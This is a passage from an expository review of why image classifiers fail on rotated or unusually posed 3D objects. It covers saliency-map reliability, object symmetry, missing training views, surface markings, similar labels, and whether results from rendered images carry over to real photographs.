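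In 79.3% of the viewpoints, at least one change of liquid changed ResNet-18's label. Each comparison kept the viewpoint fixed, so neither the handle nor the camera height can explain these changes. This is good evidence that the contents affect the network's label for this mug.

A viewpoint counts as unstable if even one mixture changes the label, so testing more mixtures can only lower the percentage of stable viewpoints. The percentage therefore does not measure how strong the effect is. If 30 mixtures each changed the label in 5% of cases, independently, only 21% of viewpoints would be stable. Real mixtures are not independent, because similar ones look alike, but the example shows that the figure could be near 20% even if each mixture rarely changes the label.

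The network may also be unstable in general. It recognises this mug poorly even in easy poses, and when a network gives several labels similar scores, any visible change may switch its top label. Recolouring the table by a similar amount, while keeping the liquid the same, would show how often this happens.

The direction of the changes is stronger evidence for the coffee hypothesis than the 20.7% figure. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". General instability would not produce this pattern. However, the demonstration heatmap counted "cup" as correct, which is reasonable for a mug of milk, so some of the changes in the liquid experiment would not have lowered the accuracy shown on that map.

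The experiment also does not fully explain the original blue patch. It compares liquids in views that all show the interior, whereas the heatmap compares those views with others that hide it. Connecting the two would require the accuracy for an empty mug and a mug of coffee in the same poses. Suppose the empty mug scored 0.25 from above, the mug of coffee 0.45, and side views 0.83. The missing coffee would then account for 0.20 of the 0.58 difference, leaving 0.38 for the outline, the handle and other effects of the pose. Leclerc and colleagues report the effects of the liquids relative to one another, but not this comparison.

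It is also unclear what the network responds to in the coffee. It may have learned that mugs contain coffee, as the hypothesis assumes. But a dark liquid also makes the round opening stand out against a pale wall, which could make the mug's shape easier to detect. Filling the mug with a dark blue liquid would help distinguish between the two explanations, since it would keep the contrast of coffee but change the colour.

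### Saliency maps

A saliency map looks similar to a surface heatmap but answers a different question. It colours the pixels of a single image according to how much they influence one of the network's outputs, usually the score of the label it chose. The simplest kind uses the gradient

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

where S is the score of the class and x is the image. A pixel has a large value if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

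Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer consists of many channels, each a coarse grid that records where in the picture some learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel to get a weight, then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive values:

map = max(0, Σ weightₖ · channelₖ)

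Software enlarges the heatmap and lays it over the image. For a ResNet with a 224-pixel input, the heatmap has only 7 × 7 positions before it is enlarged, so the smooth patches in the final picture are much less precise than they look.

| | Surface heatmap | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Many renders of one 3D model | One image, including a photograph |
| Colour at a point | Accuracy when the point is visible | Influence on one class score |
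| Needs the correct label | Yes | No |
| Needs access to the network's internals | No | Yes, for gradient methods |

If a network classifies an overturned mug as a bucket and Grad-CAM highlights the mug's opening, the map suggests that the opening supported the answer "bucket" in that image. It does not show whether the network would recognise the mug from the side, or how many orientations cause the same mistake. It also cannot mark a hidden handle, even if the handle's absence from view caused the error. A surface heatmap shows that the network does worse on views from a particular side, but not whether the surface visible from there influenced the answer.

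A saliency map is only useful here if it reflects how the network works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing the learned weights in Inception-v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even though the network no longer worked.

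In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. A map that outlines a drill may therefore explain little about why the network misnamed it.

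A map can pass these tests and still mark the wrong pixels, because they show only that the map depends on the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) checks the marked pixels more directly, on 200 images of hand signs. The deletion test removes pixels from the most to the least salient and records how fast the probability of the predicted class falls. The insertion test adds them back in the same order. Grad-CAM did clearly better than a random ranking on both. Grad-CAM++, a variant, gave sharper maps around the fingers but did worse than Grad-CAM. When the network was given only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97% on average, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM's region. The network apparently used the whole hand, while the Grad-CAM++ map left parts of it out.

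Such tests can mislead, since the probability may fall simply because a picture with a hole in it is unlike the training pictures. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) raises this problem and reports that different tests often rank the same methods differently. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that results depend on how large the removed pieces are and what replaces them. It also cites earlier work in which several saliency methods did little better than random rankings. Grad-CAM's good result on hand signs therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work well on a ResNet-18 classifying overturned mugs.

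A heatmap may also mislead readers about which part of an object influenced a classifier. In an experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned to use a marker added to its training images as a shortcut. It scored 98.0% on marked test images but 63.0% on clean ones. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the marker in all of the marked images. In clean images, it still fell on the marker's usual place 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple saliency map. The textbook considers this an advantage of Grad-CAM because it reveals the shortcut even when the marker is missing. The marker's absence may have influenced the classifier's answer, but someone who saw only the clean image would probably attribute that answer to whatever part of the object was at the peak.

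### Projecting saliency onto 3D models

A UV map can carry saliency values to the surface as easily as right and wrong answers. Averaging the saliency at point p over the renders that show it gives

I(p) = total saliency at p ÷ number of renders in which p is visible

Comparing I(p) with H(p) could help explain the errors on the mug. If the interior had low accuracy and strongly influenced the wrong labels, it would be a likely cause of the errors. If it had low accuracy but little influence, that would suggest that the interior merely tends to be visible in difficult poses. The comparison would require a saliency method that works for the network.

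Several later methods project explanations in this way for other purposes. *Revisiting the Role of Texture in 3D Person Re-identification* deals with systems that match pictures of the same person, and projects the network's activation onto a 3D model of the body. A mask separates the visible and hidden parts of the surface, so a user can see whether the system gives weight to body parts hidden from the camera.

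In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) built a classifier called CAVE that represents each class as a simple 3D volume with learned features on its surface. They group these features into "concepts", which often correspond to parts such as a wheel. For each concept, they trace its contribution back to the pixels of 100 test images, then add up the results on the faces of a 3D model. The total forms one compact patch if the concept marks the front wheel of a bicycle in every view, but spreads out if it marks the wheel in some views and the saddle in others.

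They turned this idea into a score for 3D consistency, which compares the values on each face between images. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning*, a later version of the work by Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, uses a scale on which higher is better. CAVE scored 0.40 on Pascal3D+, a collection of photographs with matching 3D models, and the best competing method scored 0.28. CAVE's concepts were less consistent on photographs with unusual poses, weather or surroundings, where it scored 0.24 and the best competing method scored 0.15. Pham and colleagues designed both the classifier and the score, so an independent comparison would be useful.

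A classifier can have a high consistency score and still be wrong. For example, it could find the same wheel in every view of a bicycle but mislabel the bicycle whenever it lies on its side. The term "mesh saliency" can also be misunderstood. In the work that *Textured Mesh Saliency* (2024) reviews, it refers to predictions of where people look on a 3D object. Some of those methods also combine maps from several views, and the resulting pictures resemble 3DB's heatmaps. But a bright patch on them marks a part that attracts human attention, whether or not a classifier can name the object when that part is in view.

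## Why pose matters more for some objects than for others

Inception-v3 recognised an umbrella in about half of its random poses but a jeep in about one in 340. Alcorn and colleagues drew the poses of all 30 objects from the same ranges, so the gap must come from the objects themselves or from what the network had learned about them. The table gives every object's score, pooled over the three lighting levels.

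| Random poses recognised | Objects |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | umbrella 49.88%, street sign 26.32%, motor scooter 20.49% |
| 5% to 20% | cell phone 14.97%, traffic light 14.95%, bald eagle 13.26%, German shepherd 9.61%, backpack 8.63%, tiger cat 7.36%, park bench 5.72%, forklift 5.20% |
| 1% to 5% | garbage truck 4.88%, fire engine 4.31%, ambulance 3.64%, school bus 3.48%, jeans 2.71%, cab 2.64%, sports car 2.50%, golf cart 2.14%, recreational vehicle 2.05%, parking meter 1.27%, trailer truck 1.27% |
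| Below 1% | police van 0.95%, tow truck 0.87%, pickup 0.86%, minibus 0.83%, minivan 0.66%, beach wagon 0.60%, moving van 0.45%, jeep 0.29% |

All eight objects that score below 1% are vehicles. The median score is 2.05% for the 19 vehicles and 9.61% for the other 11 objects. The motor scooter is the exception, scoring almost four times as high as the next-best vehicle, the forklift.

Each score is based on three million renders, so chance hardly affects it. Steep poses were oversampled, which does affect the scores but can't explain the widest gaps. Weighting all orientations equally would raise the jeep's score to 0.46% at most, and the umbrella's could not fall below 29% even if all its correct renders came from the steepest poses. The order of the jeep and the moving van is much less certain, since the same correction or a change of lighting could reverse it.

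The contrast between the drill and the balls that Leclerc and colleagues found with ResNet-18 is of the same kind.

### One model per category, and low baselines

The jeep's score comes from a single 3D model. Alcorn and colleagues used one model for each of their 30 classes, and Leclerc and colleagues used 19 models for 16 classes. Another jeep, with a spare wheel on its back door or a different colour, might score several times as high, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the particular model for an effect of the category.

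Using more object models per category reduces this risk. If the range of accuracy varies between drills with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an estimate of the category's average range has a standard error of 15 points when based on one drill, and 15 ÷ √5, or about 7 points, when based on five. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) describes a test set with about five models per class (92 models in 18 classes), each rendered under 27 kinds of lighting.

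Low baselines cause a different problem. The following figures are for ResNet-18 on two sets of images. One set shows Leclerc and colleagues' 3D models in easy poses against a white background, and the other contains ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

| Object | Easy renders | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
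| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

Classifiers do better on renders of the drill than on photographs of it, so a poor 3D model is unlikely to explain the drill's sensitivity. They do far worse on renders of the bowl and the mug than on photographs, and these low scores can make the two objects look insensitive to orientation.

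Suppose that tipping an object over halves a classifier's accuracy on it, and that a tester makes 50 renders of each object before tipping and 50 after. Correct answers for the banana fall from about 48 to 24, a drop of more than six standard errors, which is easy to detect. Correct answers for the mug fall from about seven to three or four, a drop of about one standard error. In a box plot, the banana would have a tall box and the mug a short one, although tipping halved accuracy on both.

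The 2022 study avoids much of this problem by using object models that the networks classified well in a canonical pose under good lighting. Its main measure is how many of the initially correct predictions stay correct when the scene changes. This measure would not solve the problem for the mug, because it would exclude nearly 87% of the mug's renders before the comparison began.

Baseline accuracy may also affect Alcorn and colleagues' ranking of objects. Their 83% accuracy for upright views is an average over all 30 objects, so one object could have been misclassified in every upright view if the others averaged 86%. Some of the vehicles at the bottom of the ranking may therefore have been hard to classify even when upright.

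### Symmetry

Symmetry is the one explanation that follows from geometry alone. Write Q for the whole turn, R(yaw) · R(pitch) · R(roll), so that a point v on the object's surface moves to T + Qv. A rotation S is a symmetry if it maps the object onto itself, colours included. Applying S before Q moves the point to T + QSv. But S only exchanges points of the object for other, identical points, so the renderer produces the same picture as before, and the classifier gives the same answer:

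render(Q · S) = render(Q), and therefore A(o, Q · S) = A(o, Q)

A plain ball looks the same however it is rotated. If the light, the background and the ball's position also stay the same, any classifier must be equally accurate at all orientations, so the range in accuracy is zero.

Many objects have partial symmetry. An open umbrella with eight equal panels looks the same after a 45° turn about its shaft, apart from the handle, so its appearance depends mostly on where the shaft points. A jeep has no such axis and looks different after each turn. This difference may partly explain why the umbrella ranks first, but Alcorn and colleagues did not vary the symmetry of any object, so the link is an inference.

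Leclerc and colleagues compared accuracy on spherical and non-spherical objects. As heading and tilt changed, average accuracy fell for the non-spherical objects but not for the spherical ones, as expected given that a sphere has the same outline from every angle.

Accuracy on a symmetric object stays the same as the object rotates, but it can still be low. When Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random-pose test with five balls, the error rates were 4%, 4% and 5% for three soccer balls, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. A ping-pong ball looks the same from every side, apart from any printed logo, so orientation can hardly have caused its errors. Its distance, place in the frame and resemblance to other balls are more likely causes. Alcorn and colleagues note that many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" and "billiard ball" for the ping-pong ball.

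Inception-v3 recognised the soccer balls about 96% of the time, even though their distances and positions came from the same ranges as the jeep's. Great distance and an off-centre position are therefore not enough, in general, to make the network fail. They may still reduce accuracy more for a jeep, whose windows and wheels blur as it shrinks, than for a ball with a bold black-and-white pattern.

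The three soccer balls also scored within a point of one another, which is some evidence that their high accuracy is typical of the category and not just of one model that happened to score well. Alcorn and colleagues do not establish whether the high accuracy comes from the ball's pattern or from the variety of soccer-ball photographs in the training set.

### What people photograph

If a network recognises the views it has seen, its sensitivity to an object's pose should depend on the range of views of that object in its training photographs. Psychologists have studied which views people prefer since Palmer, Rosch and Chase introduced the term "canonical" for such views in 1981. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) describes Palmer and colleagues' experiments with 15 familiar objects. People rated 12 photographs of each object, imagined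 the object from its name, and photographed it themselves. They favoured the same views in all three tasks, mostly oblique ones that show several sides at once, such as a car seen from a front corner. In a fourth experiment, people named objects faster the more canonical the view was.

Blanz and colleagues let 64 people turn 3D models freely on a screen and choose a view for a sales brochure. For a cow, cars and chairs, the typical choice was 35° to 42° away from the front and 8° to 15° above the horizontal, though some people chose a view from straight ahead for chairs. Among the familiar objects, people chose views from below only for aircraft.

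Choices for a brochure show how the gaps in a training set could differ between objects, although they are not a count of ImageNet photographs. People commonly photograph the underside of an aeroplane, but not of a jeep. Photographs probably show umbrellas held upright, tilted against the wind and lying on the ground, and street signs at many angles. None of the studies here counted the orientations in each class and compared the counts with accuracy, so this remains an inference about individual objects.

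Some experiments with people suggest that exposure does not fully explain why some views of an object are easier to recognise than others. Blanz and colleagues report that Edelman and Bülthoff (1992) showed people unfamiliar shapes from all sides equally often, and that people still recognised some views more easily. The differences shrank in a second session. In a later experiment, the easy views of bent paperclips differed from person to person, which is evidence against a purely geometric cause. Blanz and colleagues add that familiarity is hard to separate from function, because people mostly see a tool from the side they use it from.

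*Canonical Field Approximation*, a more recent method, measures how canonical a set of views seems to people, then interpolates between these measurements to map the views around the object. Comparing this map with a classifier's pose heatmap for the same 3D model would show whether the network fails on the views people find less canonical.

Alcorn and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour search and found no ImageNet training photographs in poses like those of the mislabelled renders. This does little to explain the differences between objects, because the result was the same for all three published examples, a cell phone, a school bus and a garbage truck. Yet Inception-v3 recognised the phone in 15% of random poses and the bus in 3.5%. The gap in the training photographs must have been less harmful for the phone, or smaller in a way the search could not measure.

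### Views borrowed from other objects

A network does not need to see every object from every side if it can transfer what it learns about one object to another. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested for this transfer in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They arranged their images in a square grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One set of images showed six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, photographed from six directions. Another had 15,000 renders of five car models, with headings that covered a quarter circle and were grouped into five bins of 18°.

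The researchers set aside one cell in every row and column of a grid of objects and viewpoints for testing, so the networks never saw, for example, a Ford Thunderbird from the side during training. They then trained networks on more and more of the remaining cells while keeping the total number of images fixed. Performance rose substantially on the unseen combinations but fell somewhat on new images of the combinations used in training, since the networks had fewer examples of each.

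The score is the geometric mean of a network's accuracy at naming the object and its accuracy at naming the viewpoint. A network with 0.9 on objects and 0.4 on viewpoints scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Accuracy on objects alone did not always rise consistently, so the benefit for ordinary classification is less certain than the combined curve suggests.

To find out how the transfer works, Madan and colleagues looked for units inside the network that respond to one category from every viewpoint. They computed

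selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

where a is the unit's average activity for its preferred category and b is its average for the others. The highest and lowest activities are those for the preferred category across viewpoints. A unit with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, whose activity for its preferred car ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, has a selectivity of 0.6, an invariance of 0.8 and a specialisation of about 0.69. The median specialisation rose as the training set included more combinations, along with performance on the unseen ones. The two rose together, which doesn't prove that the specialised units caused the improvement.

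In these experiments, every viewpoint missing for one vehicle was present for others. ImageNet probably has few photographs of any vehicle from below, so a network trained without images of a jeep's underside also has few images of minivan or pickup undersides to learn from. This would be consistent with the low scores of the whole group. However, Madan and colleagues tested only upright vehicles, and they list object symmetry among the questions for later work.

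### Errors where the training views cover everything

If missing views fully explained the problem, a network trained evenly on all views should handle them all. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, first titled "Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and transformers". They took 40 3D models in each of 11 categories from the ShapeNet collection and rendered each model 1,000 times. The camera could be anywhere on a sphere around the object, at distances from 0.5 to 8 units, and could roll to any angle. All the objects had the same plain material and the background stayed constant, so only shape and shading distinguished the categories.

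The test images came from the same ranges. A ResNet-18 correctly labelled 75% of those showing models from the training set and 70% of those showing new models. A vision transformer, which processes a picture as a series of patches, scored 58% and 59%. Both networks therefore made many errors on views that were as common in training as any others.

Madan and colleagues then checked whether the errors clustered by plotting the camera's position, its roll and the other settings for the misclassified images. They found no clear pattern, even for upside-down objects or unusual viewpoints. Inception-v3's correct answers, by contrast, clustered strongly at certain angles. This suggests that the advantage of canonical poses comes largely from the training photographs, because it disappeared when the training images favoured no pose.

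The conclusion is based on inspecting plots, and the main plots pool 11 categories. If a direction is difficult for one category and easy for another, the two effects could cancel out. Madan and colleagues also show examples for single categories, but a table of accuracy by viewpoint for each category would be stronger evidence.

They also searched for errors close to correctly labelled images. Their method, CMA-Search, tries a cluster of camera settings around the starting one and repeatedly shifts the cluster towards settings that make the network less accurate, while staying within the range used in training. With ResNet-18, it found a nearby error for 71% of the starting images, after changing the camera's position by an average of 1.83% of its range. With three transformers, it succeeded for 85% or 86% of the images with even smaller changes. Networks designed to tolerate image shifts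 did better, but the search still succeeded about half the time.

These results show that covering the full range of views does not make a network stable. They are weaker evidence that the number of training views doesn't matter, because 1,000 images per model are very few for this many parameters. The camera alone has ten parameters, and splitting the range of each in half gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or about one image of each model per combination, before any variation in the lights. A test image can therefore lie well inside the training range and still be unlike every training image of that object.

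Madan and colleagues' experiments with simple numerical data support the same conclusion. They trained small networks to separate two groups of random points and found that the networks became stable once the training set was large enough. Raising the number of dimensions from 20 to 100 increased the number of points needed almost a hundredfold, and with 500 dimensions even ten million points were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the misclassified points to a training set of 100,000 did not help.

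Their explanation is that in many dimensions most examples lie near a true boundary between classes, so a slightly misplaced boundary affects nearly all of them. In the numerical data, the errors lay in a strip along the boundary. They could not repeat this check for images because nobody can say exactly where "car" ends and another category begins, so the explanation is untested for real objects.

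If networks need dense coverage of poses in training, symmetric objects may need fewer training views, though neither study tested this. A jeep's pose has six numbers that affect the picture. A plain ball's has three, because its orientation makes no difference, and an object that looks the same at every angle about its axis has five. If a network needed examples at ten values of each number, the jeep would require a million training views, the object with an axis 100,000 and the ball 1,000. With roughly 1,300 photographs in each ImageNet class, only the ball would come close to full coverage. Real networks interpolate and transfer between objects, so they need fewer views than this, but the ranking could still hold.

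### Hidden and foreshortened parts

Some views contain less information about an object than others. A drill seen from the side shows its grip, its trigger and its long barrel. From the front, it shows a small disc with a handle below it. An object is foreshortened when its long axis points towards the camera. If the axis makes an angle φ with the line of sight, the visible length is approximately

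visible length = L · sin(φ)

where L is the full length. At 30° the object appears half as long as it is, and at 10° about a sixth. A tennis ball loses nothing in this way.

Foreshortening can't be the main reason for the lowest scores, though, because too few orientations involve it. If all directions are equally likely, the long axis lies within φ of the line of sight, counting both ends, in a fraction 1 − cos(φ) of orientations, which is 13.4% for φ = 30°. Even if the jeep were unrecognisable in all of these, that would not explain why Inception-v3 also failed on nearly all of the other 86.6%.

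Hidden parts are a broader explanation, since a view can hide a part without shortening the object. A van seen from below shows none of its windows, lights or doors, and half of all viewing directions are from below. The motor scooter's high score fits this explanation. Its wheels, handlebars and seat stick out from a narrow body, so some of them are visible from most directions, whereas a moving van seen from above or behind may look like little more than a rectangle. This comparison is only suggestive, since it involves just two models, which also differ in many other ways.

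A turned object that no longer shows its usual features can resemble something else. Alcorn and colleagues found examples consistent with this in a second nearest-neighbour search, which compared mislabelled renders with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Some of the closest photographs belonged to the class that the network had wrongly chosen. The researchers describe these examples as cherry-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

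Cooper and colleagues' formula for predicting accuracy at unseen orientations worked best with different terms for jointed figures and compact vehicles, which implies that shape affects which rotations are difficult. However, the errors of evenly trained networks showed no clear pattern. If end-on views were inherently hard, errors should have clustered there, unless pooling the categories hid them.

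Removing the trigger and grip from the drill's 3D model would test this directly. If the edited drill scored as poorly from the side as the intact drill does from the front, those parts being hidden from the front would account for the difference between the two views.

### Surface markings

Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on surface patterns. Leclerc and colleagues tested this by wrapping eight objects, including a hammer and a teapot, in seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile, for 56 combinations. ResNet-18's accuracy on images it had labelled correctly before the change fell by 90% to 95% with every skin. The new labels usually matched the skin better than the shape. The pitcher was an exception, as the network most often labelled it "vase". Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their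 shape.

If a network identifies an object by its surface, pose should matter less when the identifying pattern covers the whole object than when it is on only one side. The black-and-white panels of a soccer ball and the yellow felt of a tennis ball are visible from every angle, but the lettering on a street sign disappears when the sign is turned around. The experiment with animal skins shows that surfaces matter, but not that the way a pattern is distributed over an object determines how sensitive recognition is to pose.

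The scores for vehicles give some support to this second step. School buses, fire engines, ambulances and cabs usually have a distinctive colour or markings on all sides, and these four models average 3.5%. Six vehicles that usually have neither (the jeep, moving van, beach wagon, minivan, minibus and pickup) average 0.6%. However, these groups were chosen after the scores were known, and the police van doesn't fit the pattern. It scores 0.95%, although such vans normally have markings. The street sign doesn't fit easily either, because it has lettering on one face but ranks second of all 30 objects.

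The results for the balls are ambiguous too. The soccer balls did far better than the plain ping-pong ball, but the volleyball, which has visible panels, did almost as badly as the ping-pong ball. Testers could isolate the effect of the pattern by rendering the ping-pong ball with a soccer ball's pattern and the soccer ball in plain white. They would need to score the answers by shape and allow for the fact that the network can't distinguish a patterned ping-pong ball from a small soccer ball.

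Classifiers do not always need markings to recognize an object. After training on all viewpoints, Madan and colleagues' networks reached about 70% accuracy on new objects with no markings. These networks had only 11 categories to choose from, so shape alone was more likely to be enough than it is with ImageNet's 1,000.

### Labels with close rivals

ImageNet has separate labels for minivans, minibuses, beach wagons, jeeps, pickups, police vans and moving vans, so a network that recognises an overturned minivan as some kind of van can still choose the wrong one. Umbrellas have no such similar labels, so the same degree of visual confusion that would get a minivan mislabelled would not affect an umbrella's label.

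Near misses are common in upright views, where the correct label was among Inception-v3's first five choices in about four fifths of its errors. There is no corresponding figure for random poses, but the variety of wrong labels suggests that many of those errors were complete failures. The median object received 240 different wrong labels with high confidence, more than the number of classes that closely resemble any one vehicle.

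The tests with the detector YOLOv3 are a better check because its labels are much coarser. It has 80 labels, and a beach wagon and a police van both count as "car". If fine distinctions were the main problem, YOLOv3 should recognise most of the vehicles that Inception-v3 had mislabelled.

| Object | Correct label for YOLOv3 | Upright views | Poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
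| Beach wagon | car | 94.4% | 17.2% |
| Police van | car | 100% | 4.1% |
| Trailer truck | truck | 100% | 1.9% |
| Moving van | truck | 100% | 1.1% |
| School bus | bus | 100% | 0.3% |
| Motor scooter | motorcycle | 100% | 28.4% |
| German shepherd | dog | 88.9% | 30.1% |
| Bald eagle | bird | 94.1% | 44.2% |

YOLOv3 failed on at least 83% of these poses for every four-wheeled vehicle in the table, although it had recognised nearly all of their upright views. Coarser labels therefore did not remove the problem. Low baselines are also an unlikely explanation for this detector's failures, since its accuracy fell the most for the school bus and the moving van, which both started at 100%.

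Two features of the test limit how far it can rule out rivalry between similar labels as a cause of errors. YOLOv3 still has separate labels for "car", "truck" and "bus", so a van can still have rival labels. Alcorn and colleagues also selected errors that Inception-v3 had made with a confidence of at least 0.9. A network often divides its probability between close rivals, so this selection may have left out many of the errors that rivalry causes.

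Inception-v3 recognised the German shepherd in 9.61% of random poses, three times the median, even though ImageNet includes more than a hundred other dog breeds. This also counts against the explanation, because if the number of similar labels determined how often an object is recognised, the German shepherd should be near the bottom.

In people, the effect of an unusual view seems to depend on having to choose a name. Liter and Bülthoff (1997) found that, in the words of their title, "View canonicality affects naming but not name verification of common objects". Verification means deciding whether a given name fits the picture, which removes most of the competition between names. An image classifier always performs the naming task, but a tester could imitate verification by comparing its probabilities for only two labels, such as "minivan" and "umbrella".

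Merging labels is another test that would need no new renders. A tester would count any van, car or truck label as correct for the minivan and recompute the scores from the log. This would make a correct guess more likely for vehicles, so a fair comparison would accept equally many labels for the umbrella and the street sign. The test would still not settle the role of markings, because the plainest vehicles in Alcorn and colleagues' collection also have the most similar labels. Painting one minivan model in several colours and patterns would separate the effect of markings from that of similar labels, since the model's shape and label would stay the same.

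## Whether results from rendered objects hold for photographs

A render of an overturned drill differs from an ordinary photograph of a drill in more than its pose. The metal may look too dull, the shadows too soft, or the background may be a uniform grey, and any of these could mislead a classifier trained on photographs. Some of the sensitivity measured in renders might therefore come from the graphics software and be absent in photographs. The bowl in Leclerc and colleagues' collection provides some evidence for this, because ResNet-18 did far worse on the easy renders of it than on ImageNet's photographs of bowls.

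### Comparisons that separate pose from rendering

Separating the two causes takes four measurements of the same object. The numbers here are invented.

| | Easy pose | Turned pose |
|---|---|---|
| Render | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Photograph | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Accuracy differs by 0.70 between renders of turned objects and ordinary photographs, but this includes the effects of both pose and rendering. Turning the object lowers accuracy by 0.60 in renders and 0.30 in photographs, so half of the fall in renders would be due to the rendering software. This problem can't be detected from renders of objects in easy poses, because classifiers score almost as well on them as on photographs. Flaws in a rendered material can matter more in some poses than in others, for example when a drill seen from the front shows little except its metal chuck. Photographs of objects in difficult poses are needed to separate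 the effects of pose and rendering.

Of the three possible causes, the plain background is the least likely to explain the failures. Inception-v3 recognised most upright objects on plain white, and ResNet-18 did better on the mug when the background was clean. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, also found that removing the background helps. He further trained three copies of ResNet-18 on photographs of ten kinds of object, one using whole photographs, one using only the box around the object, and one using the object cut out and placed on a dark background. Their accuracies were 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, and the copy trained on cut-out objects was the most robust to in-plane rotation, changes of scale and sideways shifts. However, each copy was tested on the kind of picture it was trained on, whereas few of Inception-v3's training images showed objects on plain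 grey.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues tested their renders by physically rebuilding the scenes. They furnished a small studio and made a 3D model of it, copying its geometry, materials and lighting. They rendered household objects in this virtual room in a range of realistic poses and positions. For each object, they chose five scenes that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified.

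To recreate a scene, the researchers placed the real object roughly where the render showed it. A phone app overlaid a translucent copy of the render, or only its edges, on the live camera view so they could line up the object and the room with the render before taking the photograph. In 85% of cases, ResNet-18 was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both.

The room, the object and the network stayed the same across an object's ten scenes, so its successes and failures differed mainly in pose and position. Real objects placed in poses that had failed in simulation usually went unrecognised too, which suggests that faulty simulated materials did not cause most of those failures.

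Renders and photographs agreed more often for objects made of simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill. 3D scanning doesn't capture how metal reflects light and tends to record reflections as part of the surface colour, so the team had adjusted the materials by hand. The drill is the best-known example of a pose-sensitive object in these tests, yet its renders predict photographs less well than most. With only ten scenes per object, the difference between materials is tentative, as Leclerc and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the true agreement rate for an object were 85%, its renders and photographs would agree in seven or fewer of the ten scenes about 18% of the time.

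The bowl's easy renders scored very badly, but the results for its renders and photographs agreed well. If poor rendering had caused the low score, there would have been many scenes in which the render failed and the photograph succeeded. The cause is therefore probably that particular bowl, which may look unlike the bowls in ImageNet.

The 85% figure could underestimate how realistic the renders are. The alignment was imperfect, and a turn of about 10° is often enough to change a classifier's answer. The network might also give different answers to two photographs taken moments apart with a handheld phone. Photographing each scene twice would have shown how much agreement is possible.

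### Predictive values and error rates

An overall agreement rate combines two quantities that Leclerc and colleagues also report for each object:

positive predictive value (PPV) = share of correctly classified renders whose photographs are also correctly classified

negative predictive value (NPV) = share of misclassified renders whose photographs are also misclassified

A low NPV would support the objection, because it would mean that many failures exist only in simulation. The sample contains equal numbers of correct and misclassified renders, so the agreement rate is the average of the PPV and the NPV. That average is 0.85 and the PPV cannot exceed 1, so the NPV over all objects must be at least 0.70. At most about 30% of the failures in the sample can therefore have been artefacts of rendering or alignment.

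The same balance prevents anyone from reading a real-world error rate off the sample. If c is the share of all renders that the classifier gets right, the expected error rate on matching photographs is

photo error = (1 − PPV) · c + NPV · (1 − c)

Suppose that the PPV is 0.90 and the NPV is 0.80, which is one of many pairs that average 0.85.

| Share of renders correct (c) | Photographs misclassified | Agreement |
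|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17% | 89% |
| 0.50 (the balanced sample) | 45% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 73% | 81% |

The error rate runs from 17% to 73%, although the renders are equally trustworthy in every row. It is 45% in the middle row only because half the scenes were chosen from the failures. To estimate the error rate in a workshop, a tester would need c for the poses that occur there, and would have to draw scenes at random from the successes and from the failures. Leclerc and colleagues do not describe how they picked the five scenes of each kind. If they favoured clear successes and clear failures, both predictive values would be too high for borderline scenes.

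Balancing the sample also makes the agreement rate harder to reach by chance. If results on photographs and renders were unrelated, they would agree in about half of the balanced cases. In a sample where the network fails on 97% of renders, failing on every photograph would give 97% agreement, even if the renders were poor.

### Matching renders to photographs from the internet

Alcorn and colleagues started from photographs. They gathered 17 additional 3D models that exactly matched real objects they could find in photographs, such as a particular model of Mercedes. For each photograph, they erased the object with an image editor, filled the hole with matching background, and rendered the 3D model there in the same pose. Because the render and the photograph share the same surroundings, a plain backdrop can't explain any difference in how they are classified.

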